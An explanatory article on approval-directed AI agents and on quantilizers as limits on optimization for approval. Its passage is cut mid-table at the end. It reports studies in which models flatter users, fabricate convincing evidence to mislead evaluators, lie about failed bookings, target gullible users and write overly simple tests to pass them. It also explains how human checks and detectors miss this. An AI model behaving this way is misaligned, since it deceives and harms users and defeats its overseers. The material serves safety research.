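# Limiting how hard an AI agent optimizes for approval, as a defense against manipulation of the approver

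## What an approval-seeking agent is and how it can manipulate its approver

An approval-directed agent is an AI system that chooses each action by how highly a particular person, the approver, would rate it. The approver is also called the overseer, supervisor or evaluator in papers, and a model of a person can fill the role too. The rating, called approval, takes the action's expected consequences into account. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the design in 2014 as an alternative to goal-directed agents, which choose actions by the outcomes they lead to.

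A person can rate an action highly because it is good or because they have been misled, flattered or pressured. An agent that always takes the top-rated action will therefore deceive its approver whenever deception scores best. Researchers have looked for ways to prevent this by limiting how hard the agent optimizes for the rating.

### Rating actions instead of outcomes

Christiano's essay *Approval directed agents* (2014) describes a human, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. To define "at length", Christiano imagines a question-answering system good enough to predict Hugh's reply to a hypothetical. In the hypothetical, Hugh understands the situation, someone asks him how good the action is on a scale from 0 to 1, and he has a few hours to decide. Christiano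 limits the time to hours because a person who reflects for a very long time might end up with different priorities or become convinced that he lives in a simulation, while a few hours at a desk is close to ordinary life.

Hugh seldom rates anything himself, since the point is to automate. In Christiano's follow-up, *Concrete approval-directed agents*, the system carries out most actions directly but sends a small random share to the approver for review before acting on them. Training pushes the agent toward actions that would score well if they were reviewed. Developers of such systems often add an approval model (most papers call it a reward model), which learns from examples to predict the approver's ratings. The model's errors add to the approver's own.

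*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) contrasts approval with the instantaneous reward common in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and score). Instantaneous reward covers only the step just taken, while approval also covers the step's long-term consequences. Arthur could carry out a year-long project by relying on Hugh's foresight and taking, each day, the step Hugh thinks best for the year.

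How Hugh assigns ratings also affects what Arthur does, even when Arthur isn't manipulating him. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, Arthur drives across, because crossing is 99% likely to be the best action. Christiano suggests that Hugh rate crossing highly only if Arthur knows the bridge is safe, or that he give a terrible rating to crossing an unsafe bridge and a small penalty to excess caution. He thinks Hugh should probably do both.

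When playing chess, a goal-directed agent should make the moves that are actually good, whereas Arthur makes the moves that Hugh thinks are good. Christiano acknowledges that this limits the quality of the decisions to the lesser of Arthur's ability and Hugh's, because an action has to look good to both. He also lists ways to make Hugh a better judge. The imagined Hugh can have assistants, powerful computers and the benefit of hindsight, and he can rate small internal choices, such as how to explore the game tree, instead of the final move. Hugh also doesn't need to know everything. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano gives the example of two boxes, one with a diamond inside. To steer the agent well, the approver only has to work out which box more likely holds the diamond, given what the agent knows.

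In return, the designer is supposed to get tolerance for error. An agent with a slightly wrong goal works against its users and has reason to hide the problem, but Christiano argues that if Hugh is merely apathetic and rates superficially, Arthur behaves lackadaisically and somebody soon notices. This argument is good for sloppy ratings but much weaker for ratings that are accurate nearly everywhere and badly wrong in a few places, because a thorough search for the highest rating tends to find those places. Christiano concedes in the same essay that Hugh might rate some actions highly because he doesn't understand them, and that an agent maximizing his approval might find and take those actions.

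### Why the highest rating is suspect

Another of Christiano's essays, *In defense of maximization*, treats approval as a proxy for good consequences, which are what people ultimately care about. The two usually overlap, but they seem especially likely to diverge at the extremes, and Christiano gives three cases. The top-scoring proposal might cause a misunderstanding that leads the approver to expect impossibly good results. It might rest on an argument that exploits human weakness instead of honestly making a case. In the most extreme case, it might compromise the approver's computer as soon as the approver views it, and so take control of the approval signal. Christiano did not think these cases made the design unworkable, partly because approvers can use other AI systems to check proposals, though he did see room for improvement.

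In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for purposes of control, an effect now called Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes several mechanisms behind it. A mild one is regressional Goodhart, which affects a coach who drafts basketball players on height alone. Height and skill correlate imperfectly, so the tallest candidate is probably not the best, but ordinary statistics can correct for that. Extremal Goodhart is more serious. Optimization pushes into a region where the correlation no longer exists, and the change is hard to anticipate because it is sharp. According to the paper, typical outputs avoid this problem, but optimizing too hard produces atypical ones.

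How much damage follows depends on how often very large errors occur. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) write the proxy as the true goal plus a discrepancy, M = G + ξ. Here, M is the rating, G is the real worth of the action and ξ is the approver's error. They study how the average of G among cases where M exceeds a threshold changes as the threshold rises. If worth and error follow independent bell curves, this average rises with the threshold at a rate of Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)). If worth has four times the variance of error, each extra point of rating corresponds to about four fifths of a point of real worth on average.

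The same paper constructs a case with the opposite result. The error has a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly rare, and the largest errors tend to go with the least worthwhile actions. As the threshold rises, the average of G falls to zero, its lowest possible value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had already shown that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, proxy and goal correlate negatively among the top values of the proxy, so pushing for a still higher rating in that range makes things worse.

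Which case human ratings fall under is an empirical question, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common heavy tails are in real applications. Manipulation is a reason to worry that ratings fall under the bad case. Ordinary misjudgments are mostly small and go in both directions, whereas a proposal that takes control of the approval signal gets the top rating regardless of its value. Christiano's scale stops at 1, which limits the size of any single error, but a manipulative proposal only has to be rated slightly higher than the best honest one to be chosen.

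### Three routes to an undeserved rating

Here, manipulation means gaining approval by misleading, pressuring or altering the approver instead of by acting well. The boundary is blurry. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat informative advertising as legitimate and manipulative advertising as illegitimate, with propaganda, drug injections and coercive brain surgery further along the same scale. Drawing the line formally requires an account of what the person wants that is separate from how the person behaves. Such an account is hard to get, because favoring simple explanations is not enough to infer an irrational agent's preferences from its behavior.

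An agent can manipulate its approver through the content of its proposal, which influences the approver before the agent has acted. Suppose a household assistant is asked to find a cheaper phone contract. It shows a crisp plan with the monthly saving at the top and the exit fee tucked into a line about standard terms, and the user taps "approve". Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe how today's agents could come to do this without anyone intending it. Users who have to approve prompt after prompt develop approval fatigue and stop paying close attention. If developers then treat those quick approvals as evidence of success in further training, the agent can learn to produce confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. Approval is then no longer a reliable sign that an action was correct and well scrutinized, and the human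 rater has become "the exploitable part of the reward channel". Mitchell and her colleagues argue for this feedback loop from several separate findings; they did not measure it in a running system.

Tampering, by contrast, occurs when an action the agent has carried out changes the approver or the channel that carries the rating. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are and optimizes the answer. Such a system may learn behavior that makes the user easier to satisfy over time, for example by making them generally more inclined to give high ratings. This can happen without any single proposal being misleading. A cruder agent might find a button that adds points to its score.

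If the approver rates an action before the agent carries it out, the action cannot corrupt its own rating. Uesato and colleagues use this point to explain their training method, which they develop in a formal model of corrupted feedback. Christiano observes in *Abstract approval-direction* that the system then has an incentive to manipulate the rating only when it shows an action to a human, but he adds that merely viewing such an action may distort the human's judgment. Rating in advance therefore does not protect the approver from persuasive content.

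An agent can also set up a high rating over several steps that each look harmless. Suppose the assistant has to plan a week of family dinners. On Sunday it proposes a checklist for judging the plan: within budget, no dish twice, everything ready in half an hour. The user finds each item sensible. On Monday it orders seven frozen pizzas with different toppings, which meet every item on the checklist. In *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) produced a programming version of this in a language model. The agent first wrote tests that were correct but too simple, then wrote code that passed them. They call this multi-step reward hacking, which they define as an undesired strategy that earns a high total reward and includes at least two steps that are jointly necessary and individually insufficient. An approver who checks the steps one by one can easily miss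 such a strategy.

An agent can combine these routes. In another of Farquhar and colleagues' test environments, a simple grid of squares, the agent blocks a camera and then scores twice, so tampering is the first step in a longer strategy. The routes are still worth distinguishing because a remedy for one can fail to prevent another. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained only on the rating of its current step has no incentive to control later ratings. By the same analysis, it still has an incentive to make the rater believe that the current step will turn out well.

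Some kinds of manipulation are also much worse than others. In *Concrete approval-directed agents*, Christiano counts an attempt to deceive the user as recoverable, since another AI system may rebut it. He counts a threat to the user, or an attack on the user's hardware that registers approval by itself, as unrecoverable, and even a few such failures may be too many.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, did not expect deliberate manipulation to affect their results, because their models were not powerful enough to attempt it. They warned that the trends they had measured might no longer hold once models became powerful enough.

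### Measuring the departure from ordinary behavior

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Limiting how hard an agent optimizes requires a reference policy to compare it with, called the base policy. This is usually an imitation of what people do or a language model before any training on approval. Optimization pressure is how strongly a procedure favors high-rated actions over what the base policy would do.

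In an invented example, an assistant reviews its user's business plan and can write either a candid review or a flattering one. The user would rate the candid review 6 and the flattering one 9, but the candid review is really worth 6 to the user and the flattering one 2. The base policy writes the candid review 90% of the time.

| Policy | Share of flattering reviews | Average rating | Average real worth | KL divergence from the base policy |
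|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 10% | 6.3 | 5.6 | 0 nats |
| Some pressure | 50% | 7.5 | 4.0 | 0.51 nats |
| Always the top-rated review | 100% | 9.0 | 2.0 | 2.30 nats |

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. To calculate it, we divide each action's new probability by its probability under the base policy, take the natural logarithm of that ratio, and average the logarithms, weighting each by the action's new probability. For the middle row, that is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. In the last row, the agent always flatters, which the base policy does one time in ten, so the divergence is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. If the base policy flattered only one time in a hundred, always flattering would give ln 100, or 4.61 nats, because each tenfold drop in the base policy's probability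 adds 2.30 nats.

The measure does not reflect quality or honesty, so an agent that moved the same distance toward an unusually good review would get the same number.

### What a successful limit must do

A limit on optimization has to keep manipulation rare and still leave the agent better than the base policy by the true standard. Either requirement is easy to meet alone. Running the base policy unchanged keeps manipulation as rare as it was but doesn't improve the agent. Always taking the top-rated action maximizes the rating, including any part of it that is mistaken.

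*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds the second requirement into its definition of reward hacking. It counts a proxy as reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy that optimizes such a proxy gets less true reward than the base policy did. One of the paper's tests is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among many human drivers. The proxy is average speed, and the true reward is the negative of total commute time. The two are correlated under ordinary human driving. But cars that optimize only average speed learn to block the on-ramps, which keeps highway traffic moving while the cars on the ramps are stuck.

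The base policy in that simulator, a standard model of human driving, scored −2,280. Training on speed with no limit lowered the score to −57,380. Adding the best of the penalties that Laidlaw and colleagues tried for straying from the base policy raised it to −1,150, so a limit can improve on the base policy as well as prevent harm. Training directly on the true reward, which nobody can do in practice, scored only somewhat better, at −930.

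A good average does not guarantee that an agent meets the first requirement, though. An agent could beat the base policy on nearly every task and still, very rarely, send its approver a proposal that takes over the approver's computer. No limit could meet the second requirement in the example of the two reviews, because flattery is the only way to raise the rating there. A limit can help only where the base policy sometimes produces an honest proposal that is better than its usual ones, and where the approver can recognize that it is better.

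## What training on human approval has produced in language models

Developers usually train language models on approval through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare the model's answers, an approval model learns from their judgments, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. The standard method also penalizes distance from the base policy, so most of these models are already trained under some limit on optimization pressure.

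### Flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them toward impulsive acts. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement). The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

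The limit that failed here was the weight given to one reward relative to another. OpenAI does not mention a penalty for moving away from the earlier model, so the incident is not evidence for or against such a penalty.

User approval also misled OpenAI when it decided whether to launch the update. The small group of users who tried it liked it, and the automated evaluations looked good, though none of the evaluations required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and launched the update. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A test that relies on the same kind of approval as the training is unlikely to expose sycophancy, because a more flattering model does well on both.

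In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta varied how strongly they optimized a chatbot for approval. They trained an approval model to predict which chatbot messages would receive a heart emoji, which users gave to about 0.1% of messages. They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, changing only the weight on predicted hearts and keeping the rewards for helpfulness and safety the same. A KL penalty and a mild selection step, which kept the best of four candidate answers, also limited optimization in all three versions. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from users of Meta's chatbot.

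| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The goodbyes arose because users tend to leave a heart as a conversation ends. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. At the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, even to a user typing gibberish. Han and colleagues saw no such repetition at the lower weight and concluded that adjusting the weights is an effective way to limit over-optimization. But the lower weight was only a partial remedy, since goodbyes still nearly tripled and the model asked about half as many follow-up questions as before. The KL penalty and the small number of candidates did not prevent these changes either.

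Saying goodbye too often is a fairly harmless way to win approval. Agreeing with a user's false belief is worse, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when more pressure produces more of it. Suppose a user expresses a false belief, and the model can either agree or correct it. Let p be the base policy's probability of agreeing, r the approval model's rating of an answer, and β the strength of optimization, which grows as the KL penalty weakens. Under idealized training, the probability of agreeing changes by

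p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here, m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the base policy's agreeing answers, m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers, and Z is the average over all its answers. The formula also applies to the earlier business plan example, where the base policy flatters 10% of the time and the user rates flattery 9 and candor 6. The share of flattering reviews rises to 13% when β is 0.1, 33% when β is 0.5, and 69% when β is 1.

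Whether weak pressure raises or lowers agreement depends on whether agreeing or correcting answers have the higher average rating. If agreeing answers do, even slight pressure increases agreement, and a tighter limit shrinks the increase but doesn't eliminate it. Under strong pressure, a few agreeing answers with extremely high ratings can dominate m₁, so agreement can rise even when correcting answers have the higher average.

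Shapira and colleagues tested how often approval models favor agreement by adding a user's mistaken view to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available approval models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then varied the optimization pressure using best-of-n, which draws n candidates from the base policy and takes the highest-rated one. As n grew, agreement with the user's mistake became more common on the prompts where the approval model favored agreement and less common on the others. A blanket limit on optimization therefore makes answers more honest on the first group of prompts but less honest on the others, where it weakens the pressure toward correction.

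Shapira and colleagues trace the bias to the people who compare answers. They conjecture that it is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, as is usually the case with thumbs-up buttons, since that person is likely to hold any false belief the prompt contains. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward on prompts that contain a false belief, and prove that this is the smallest correction that keeps agreement from rising above the base policy's level. They have not tested the penalty in training, and it requires a detector of agreement that stays reliable while a model optimizes against the detector.

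### Misleading arguments

A model can also win approval by arguing well for a wrong answer, even when the approver has no stake in it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with hired evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge the answer and could consult the passage. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, using their own tests if they wished.

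The researchers trained two models for the question task, each with a different approval model. One approval model learned from human judgments of similar arguments, the other from user preferences on a public chatbot comparison site. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study found that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and source of approval in training | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
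|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. The evaluators in the first row ended up wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance. The training data for that row came from raters who had no time limit, so giving raters more time apparently did not solve the problem.

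The evaluators' comments help explain the numbers. Before training, the model's made-up evidence was sometimes nonsensical, and some of its arguments switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, it fabricated more convincing statistics and stuck to its position. Its programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which incorrect programs often passed. One program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The program the model wrote for the same problem before this training passed 58.3% of the full set, but it was clearly laid out and the evaluator could find the mistake.

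Wen and colleagues followed common practice for this kind of training, which normally includes a distance penalty, but they did not report the penalty's strength or compare different strengths. When they used the same optimization method but rewarded true correctness instead of approval, accuracy rose and the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted grew much less. This is good evidence that flaws in the approval signal caused the misleading behavior.

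Training on simulated audiences has produced a similar pattern. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimized language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. Deception increased even when the models were explicitly instructed to stay truthful. These figures do not measure how much deception weaker optimization would have caused, and simulated voters may be easier or harder to fool than real ones.

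### Manipulating the users who reward it

An agent that can tell its approvers apart can treat them differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this with simulated users. In most tests, a copy of Llama 3 8B played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The model in training was another copy, whose earlier safety training kept it almost entirely well behaved at the start. In each round, the researchers trained it on the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

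They first made every user's feedback exploitable, and harmful behavior emerged within a few rounds:

- As a therapist, the model encouraged addictions, violence and theft. It told a pharmacist with a gambling habit that her plan to sell medication from work was clever.
- As a booking assistant whose booking tool always failed, it claimed that the booking had succeeded, since the user could not see the error.
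- When users asked whether to try something harmful, it left out the risks.
- It strongly agreed with users' political views, however extreme.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users exploitable. Their profiles described them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while the other users' profiles described people who make their own decisions. The trained model encouraged harmful behavior in the gullible users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. In another version, the only difference was that exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to use even that difference. When the opening messages were identical and the model had to work out the user's type during the conversation, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% with the others.

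The training method has a setting for how closely the model stays to a reference version of itself. Williams and colleagues used the same value in most runs and still got harmful behavior. They did not try tightening it as a remedy, so a stricter setting might have helped.

The remedies that were tested had disappointing results. Mixing in standard safety training data had little effect, even when it made up three quarters of the total. Using GPT-4o-mini to filter out conversations in which the model behaved harmfully often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions of this approach worked best in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the problematic examples, but the model still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about bookings and began to talk users out of making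 them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter missed this even though its instructions explicitly described hiding errors as deception.

Targeting also makes manipulation hard to detect. The model trained with 2% exploitable users scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing in safety data made models look better on these tests without making the therapist less harmful.

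Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead the user to act against those values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received thumbs-up at above-average rates. An approval model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes rated the more harmful reply higher.

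Sharma and colleagues analyzed existing conversations and did not train a model on the ratings, so they found an incentive but did not measure its effect. They saw signs of severe vulnerability in about one interaction in 300, whereas the smallest share of exploitable users in the main therapy experiment by Williams and colleagues was one in 50. The two rates also measure different things, because a vulnerable person does not necessarily reward manipulation. Williams and colleagues report that manipulation showed little sign of fading as the share of exploitable users shrank, which makes the difference between the rates less reassuring.

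### Tampering

None of these models changed its own score or took over the channel that carried the ratings. Williams and colleagues call their results "feedback gaming" because their models mostly exploited weaknesses the simulated users already had. They reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as a change in what the user wants.

The test in which users asked whether to try something harmful comes closest. If the simulated user went ahead, the simulation gave them a good experience, which inclined them to rate later messages more highly. The model learned to push users toward the harmful choice, which led them to give better ratings. Williams and colleagues concede that this setup is unrealistic, and they included it to find out whether such behavior could arise at all.

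Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Denison and colleagues used a carefully designed series of training tasks to lead a language model from flattery toward tampering with its reward. The model tampered only in very rare cases. There is some evidence of lasting change in real people. Sharma and colleagues found users who had adopted conspiracy theories after the assistant validated them, and who then acted on those beliefs. But the researchers did not establish that training on approval caused the assistant's behavior, or that these users later gave higher ratings.

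### More capable agents

Most of the training experiments used small models. Wen and colleagues' models had 7 billion parameters, and the largest that Williams and colleagues trained had 27 billion. Both groups expect the problem to grow as optimization improves or models become more capable, which is plausible, but these experiments didn't test it. A more capable model can mislead more skillfully, but it can also get more answers right, so it would less often have to mislead to win approval.

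The experiments also involved very little planning. In the main tests by Williams and colleagues, conversations lasted one or two turns. When they tried up to ten turns, training became too unstable to produce noticeably more harmful behavior. With their method, new behavior arises only through random variation in the model's replies, so they could not test an agent that works out a manipulative plan in advance.

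Hired raters currently have some protection because a model usually knows nothing about the individual who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only the weaknesses that raters share. Williams and colleagues note that this protection disappears when raters talk to the model themselves. An agent able to look up its approver could learn about that person without a conversation.

The approvers in these experiments were also very different from the one Christiano had in mind, who has hours to decide and help from other AI systems. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had three minutes for a question and ten for a program, and the users of Meta's chatbot only tapped an emoji. One of the approval models learned from people with no time limit, but the evaluators who were then misled had one. The results are therefore strong evidence about hurried approval but much weaker evidence about careful, assisted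 approval.

Failing to find manipulation in a more capable model would not be very reassuring. Wen and colleagues tried a detection method based on a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at detecting a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but on their own models it did little better than guessing. Small samples can also miss rare manipulation. Wen and colleagues had people judge answers to 250 questions per task, which is enough to measure a common tendency. But if a model manipulated its approver once in 10,000 answers, a sample of that size would have only about a 2.5% chance of including an example.

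## Choosing at random among the most approved actions

An agent that always takes the top-rated action needs only one badly misjudged proposal to go wrong. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent that picks at random from a larger group of highly rated actions. She named it a quantilizer. An approval-directed version works in four steps:

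1. Draw possible actions from the base policy.
2. Rank them by predicted approval.
3. Keep the top fraction q. An action that the base policy produces often takes up more of this fraction than a rare one.
4. Pick one of the remaining actions at random, with common actions still more likely than rare ones.

When q is 1, the agent follows the base policy. As q shrinks toward zero, the agent comes closer to always taking the highest-rated action the base policy could produce.

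Suppose the base policy has 10,000 equally likely proposals, and one of them is manipulative and gets a higher rating from the approver than any honest proposal. With q = 0.01, the agent picks at random from the top 100 proposals, so it picks the manipulative one one time in 100. With q = 1/10,000, it keeps only the manipulative proposal and always picks it.

To see what the agent gains in return, suppose the honest proposals have accurate ratings spread evenly from 0 to 10, while the manipulative proposal is rated 10 but its true value is 1,000 points lower.

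| q | Proposals kept | Chance of manipulation | Average rating | Average real worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base policy) | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 in 100 | 9.95 | −0.05 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 1 in 10 | 9.995 | −90 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | certain | 10 | −990 |

Keeping the top tenth raises the average rating by 4.5 points. Narrowing that to the top hundredth adds less than half a point and makes manipulation ten times as likely. The best q here is about 0.14, but it would be about 0.014 if the manipulative proposal were worth only 10 points less than its rating. The best q therefore depends on how bad the worst misjudged proposal is, which the designer usually doesn't know.

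### The limit on hidden cost

Let p(a) be the base policy's probability of taking action a, and Q(a) the quantilizer's. The quantilizer drops the actions below its cutoff and multiplies the probability of those above it by 1/q. (An action exactly at the cutoff gets the remaining probability.) So Q(a) is never more than p(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the hidden cost of an action, meaning any harm that its rating fails to reflect. This cost is zero or positive. The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is

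Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (p(a)/q)c(a) = (1/q) × Σ p(a)c(a)

The last sum is the base policy's expected hidden cost, so the quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times as large. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of Taylor's work, gives the limit as 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. We can limit the probability of manipulation by setting the cost to 1 for manipulative actions and 0 for all others. If the base policy manipulates 1 time in 10,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most 1 time in 100. It reaches that limit only if every manipulative action makes the cutoff, as in the example.

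This result is attractive mainly because it doesn't require anyone to recognize manipulation. It holds even if the agent is completely wrong about which of its highly rated actions are honest. The limit also applies to each action separately, whereas a limit on KL divergence applies only to the average departure from the base policy.

Taylor also proved that no other rule can earn a higher average rating with the same guarantee, which is that the expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times the base policy's, whatever the hidden costs are. Those costs might all fall on a single action, and it could be any action, so the rule can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy. A quantilizer gets the highest average rating under this cap because it gives the top-rated action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next one, and so on until the probabilities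 add up to 1.

The theorem assumes that the designer knows nothing about where the hidden costs lie. A designer who was sure that manipulative proposals have the highest ratings could do better by also discarding the top of the range. In the example, discarding the top 0.1% and picking from the rest of the top 1% would eliminate manipulation. But if the designer were wrong and the manipulative proposal lay just below the discarded part, the agent would pick it one time in 90 instead of one in 100.

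MIRI describes quantilizing as a formal version of satisficing, which means settling for a good enough option. A simple satisficer might accept any action rated above 9. It could then choose the manipulative proposal every time, since that proposal's rating of 10 is good enough. It could also hand the task to another program that maximizes approval, which is a very effective way to clear the threshold. A quantilizer's base policy limits how often it can do this. If a person would delegate this way once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most once in 10,000.

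### Decisions with many steps

The factor of 1/q applies to a single choice. If the agent draws and ranks new actions at every step, the factors multiply. With q = 0.1, each step can make an action ten times as likely, so ten steps can make a particular sequence 10 billion times as likely. Suppose the manipulation in the shared example takes four steps, and the base policy takes each one with probability 1 in 10. The base policy then completes the manipulation once in 10,000 attempts, but an agent that chooses with q = 0.1 at each step might complete it every time.

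Taylor illustrated the problem with a trading agent that decides every minute whether to buy or sell one share. Its base policy is a coin flip. Another computer happens to record the trades as zeros and ones and, after a million trades, runs the file as a program. The agent never makes any single trade more than twice as likely as the coin flip would, but its trades could together form a dangerous program that a million coin flips would almost certainly not produce.

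This problem arises only when the harm depends on how the steps combine. If each step does separate damage and doesn't affect the others, the total damage is at most 1/q times the base policy's total. Flattering ten unrelated users roughly fits this case. The harm does depend on the combination when an agent spends nine messages winning a user's trust and exploits it in the tenth, as it did in the plan where a harmless checklist led to a week of frozen pizza.

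One remedy is to choose only once, at the start. The agent ranks complete plans, picks one at random from the top fraction and carries it out, so the 1/q limit applies to the hidden harm from the whole plan. It can also rank policies instead of fixed plans, which lets it respond to events along the way.

A small example shows the drawback of this. An agent makes two unrelated decisions. In each, it names a number between 0 and 1, and its score is the sum of the two numbers. The base policy picks both numbers at random.

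| Method | Average score out of 2 | Largest increase in the probability of any pair |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate choices, q = 1/8 each | 1.875 | 64 times |
| One choice among pairs, q = 1/8 | 1.67 | 8 times |
| One choice among pairs, q = 1/64 | 1.88 | 64 times |

For the same worst-case factor, choosing once gives a slightly better score than choosing twice, as Taylor's theorem implies. The separate choices do better than the pair with q = 1/8 only because they allow more risk.

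Over long tasks, though, the safer option becomes quite restrictive. The base policy would make a top-tenth decision at every one of ten independent steps only once in 10 billion attempts. An agent that chose once among whole plans with q = 0.01 would do so at most once in 100 million attempts. It could still choose plans that are better than 99% of the base policy's. But sustained skill over many steps requires a large departure from ordinary behavior, so a limit that rules out elaborate manipulation also rules out much of that skill.

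In 2018 Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, worked out a version for sequential decisions that avoids ranking whole plans. She considered a finite Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves among a fixed set of states and its action determines the chances of reaching each next state. Each state has a known reward and a hidden penalty, and all that the designer knows about the penalties is a limit on their average under the base policy. Kosoy showed that the policy with the best worst-case result is the one that maximizes

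average reward − η × (the largest value of Z_new(s)/Z_base(s) over all states s)

Z(s) is how often a policy visits state s, usually with early visits counting more than late ones, and η represents how large the hidden penalties could be. Suppose one state is "the approver has been misled" and the base policy spends 0.01% of its time there. A policy that spent 1% of its time there would have a ratio of at least 100 and lose at least 100η. If the base policy never visits a state, the ratio for visiting it is infinite, so the agent avoids it.

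Kosoy also gave an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so computing such a policy isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. But the designer has to know the states and how actions lead from one to another, and the states must contain everything the hidden cost depends on. For the trading agent, that means the whole file recorded so far, and for a personal assistant it would include how much the user has come to trust the assistant. Both would have an enormous number of states.

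### When quantilizing beats the alternatives

Taylor's theorem covers actions that may be much worse than their ratings but not better. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines other assumptions. Carey splits an action's true value into an explicit reward, which the agent can see, and an implicit reward, which it can't. Carey assumes that people demonstrating the task lose at most k points of implicit reward per action on average, because a teacher may forget to mention something important but will usually still do it during the demonstration.

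Applied to approval, with the rating as the explicit reward, Carey's results are as follows:

| What the ratings can miss | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed average worth |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of any size, but no benefit | Quantilize | Average rating of the top fraction − k/q |
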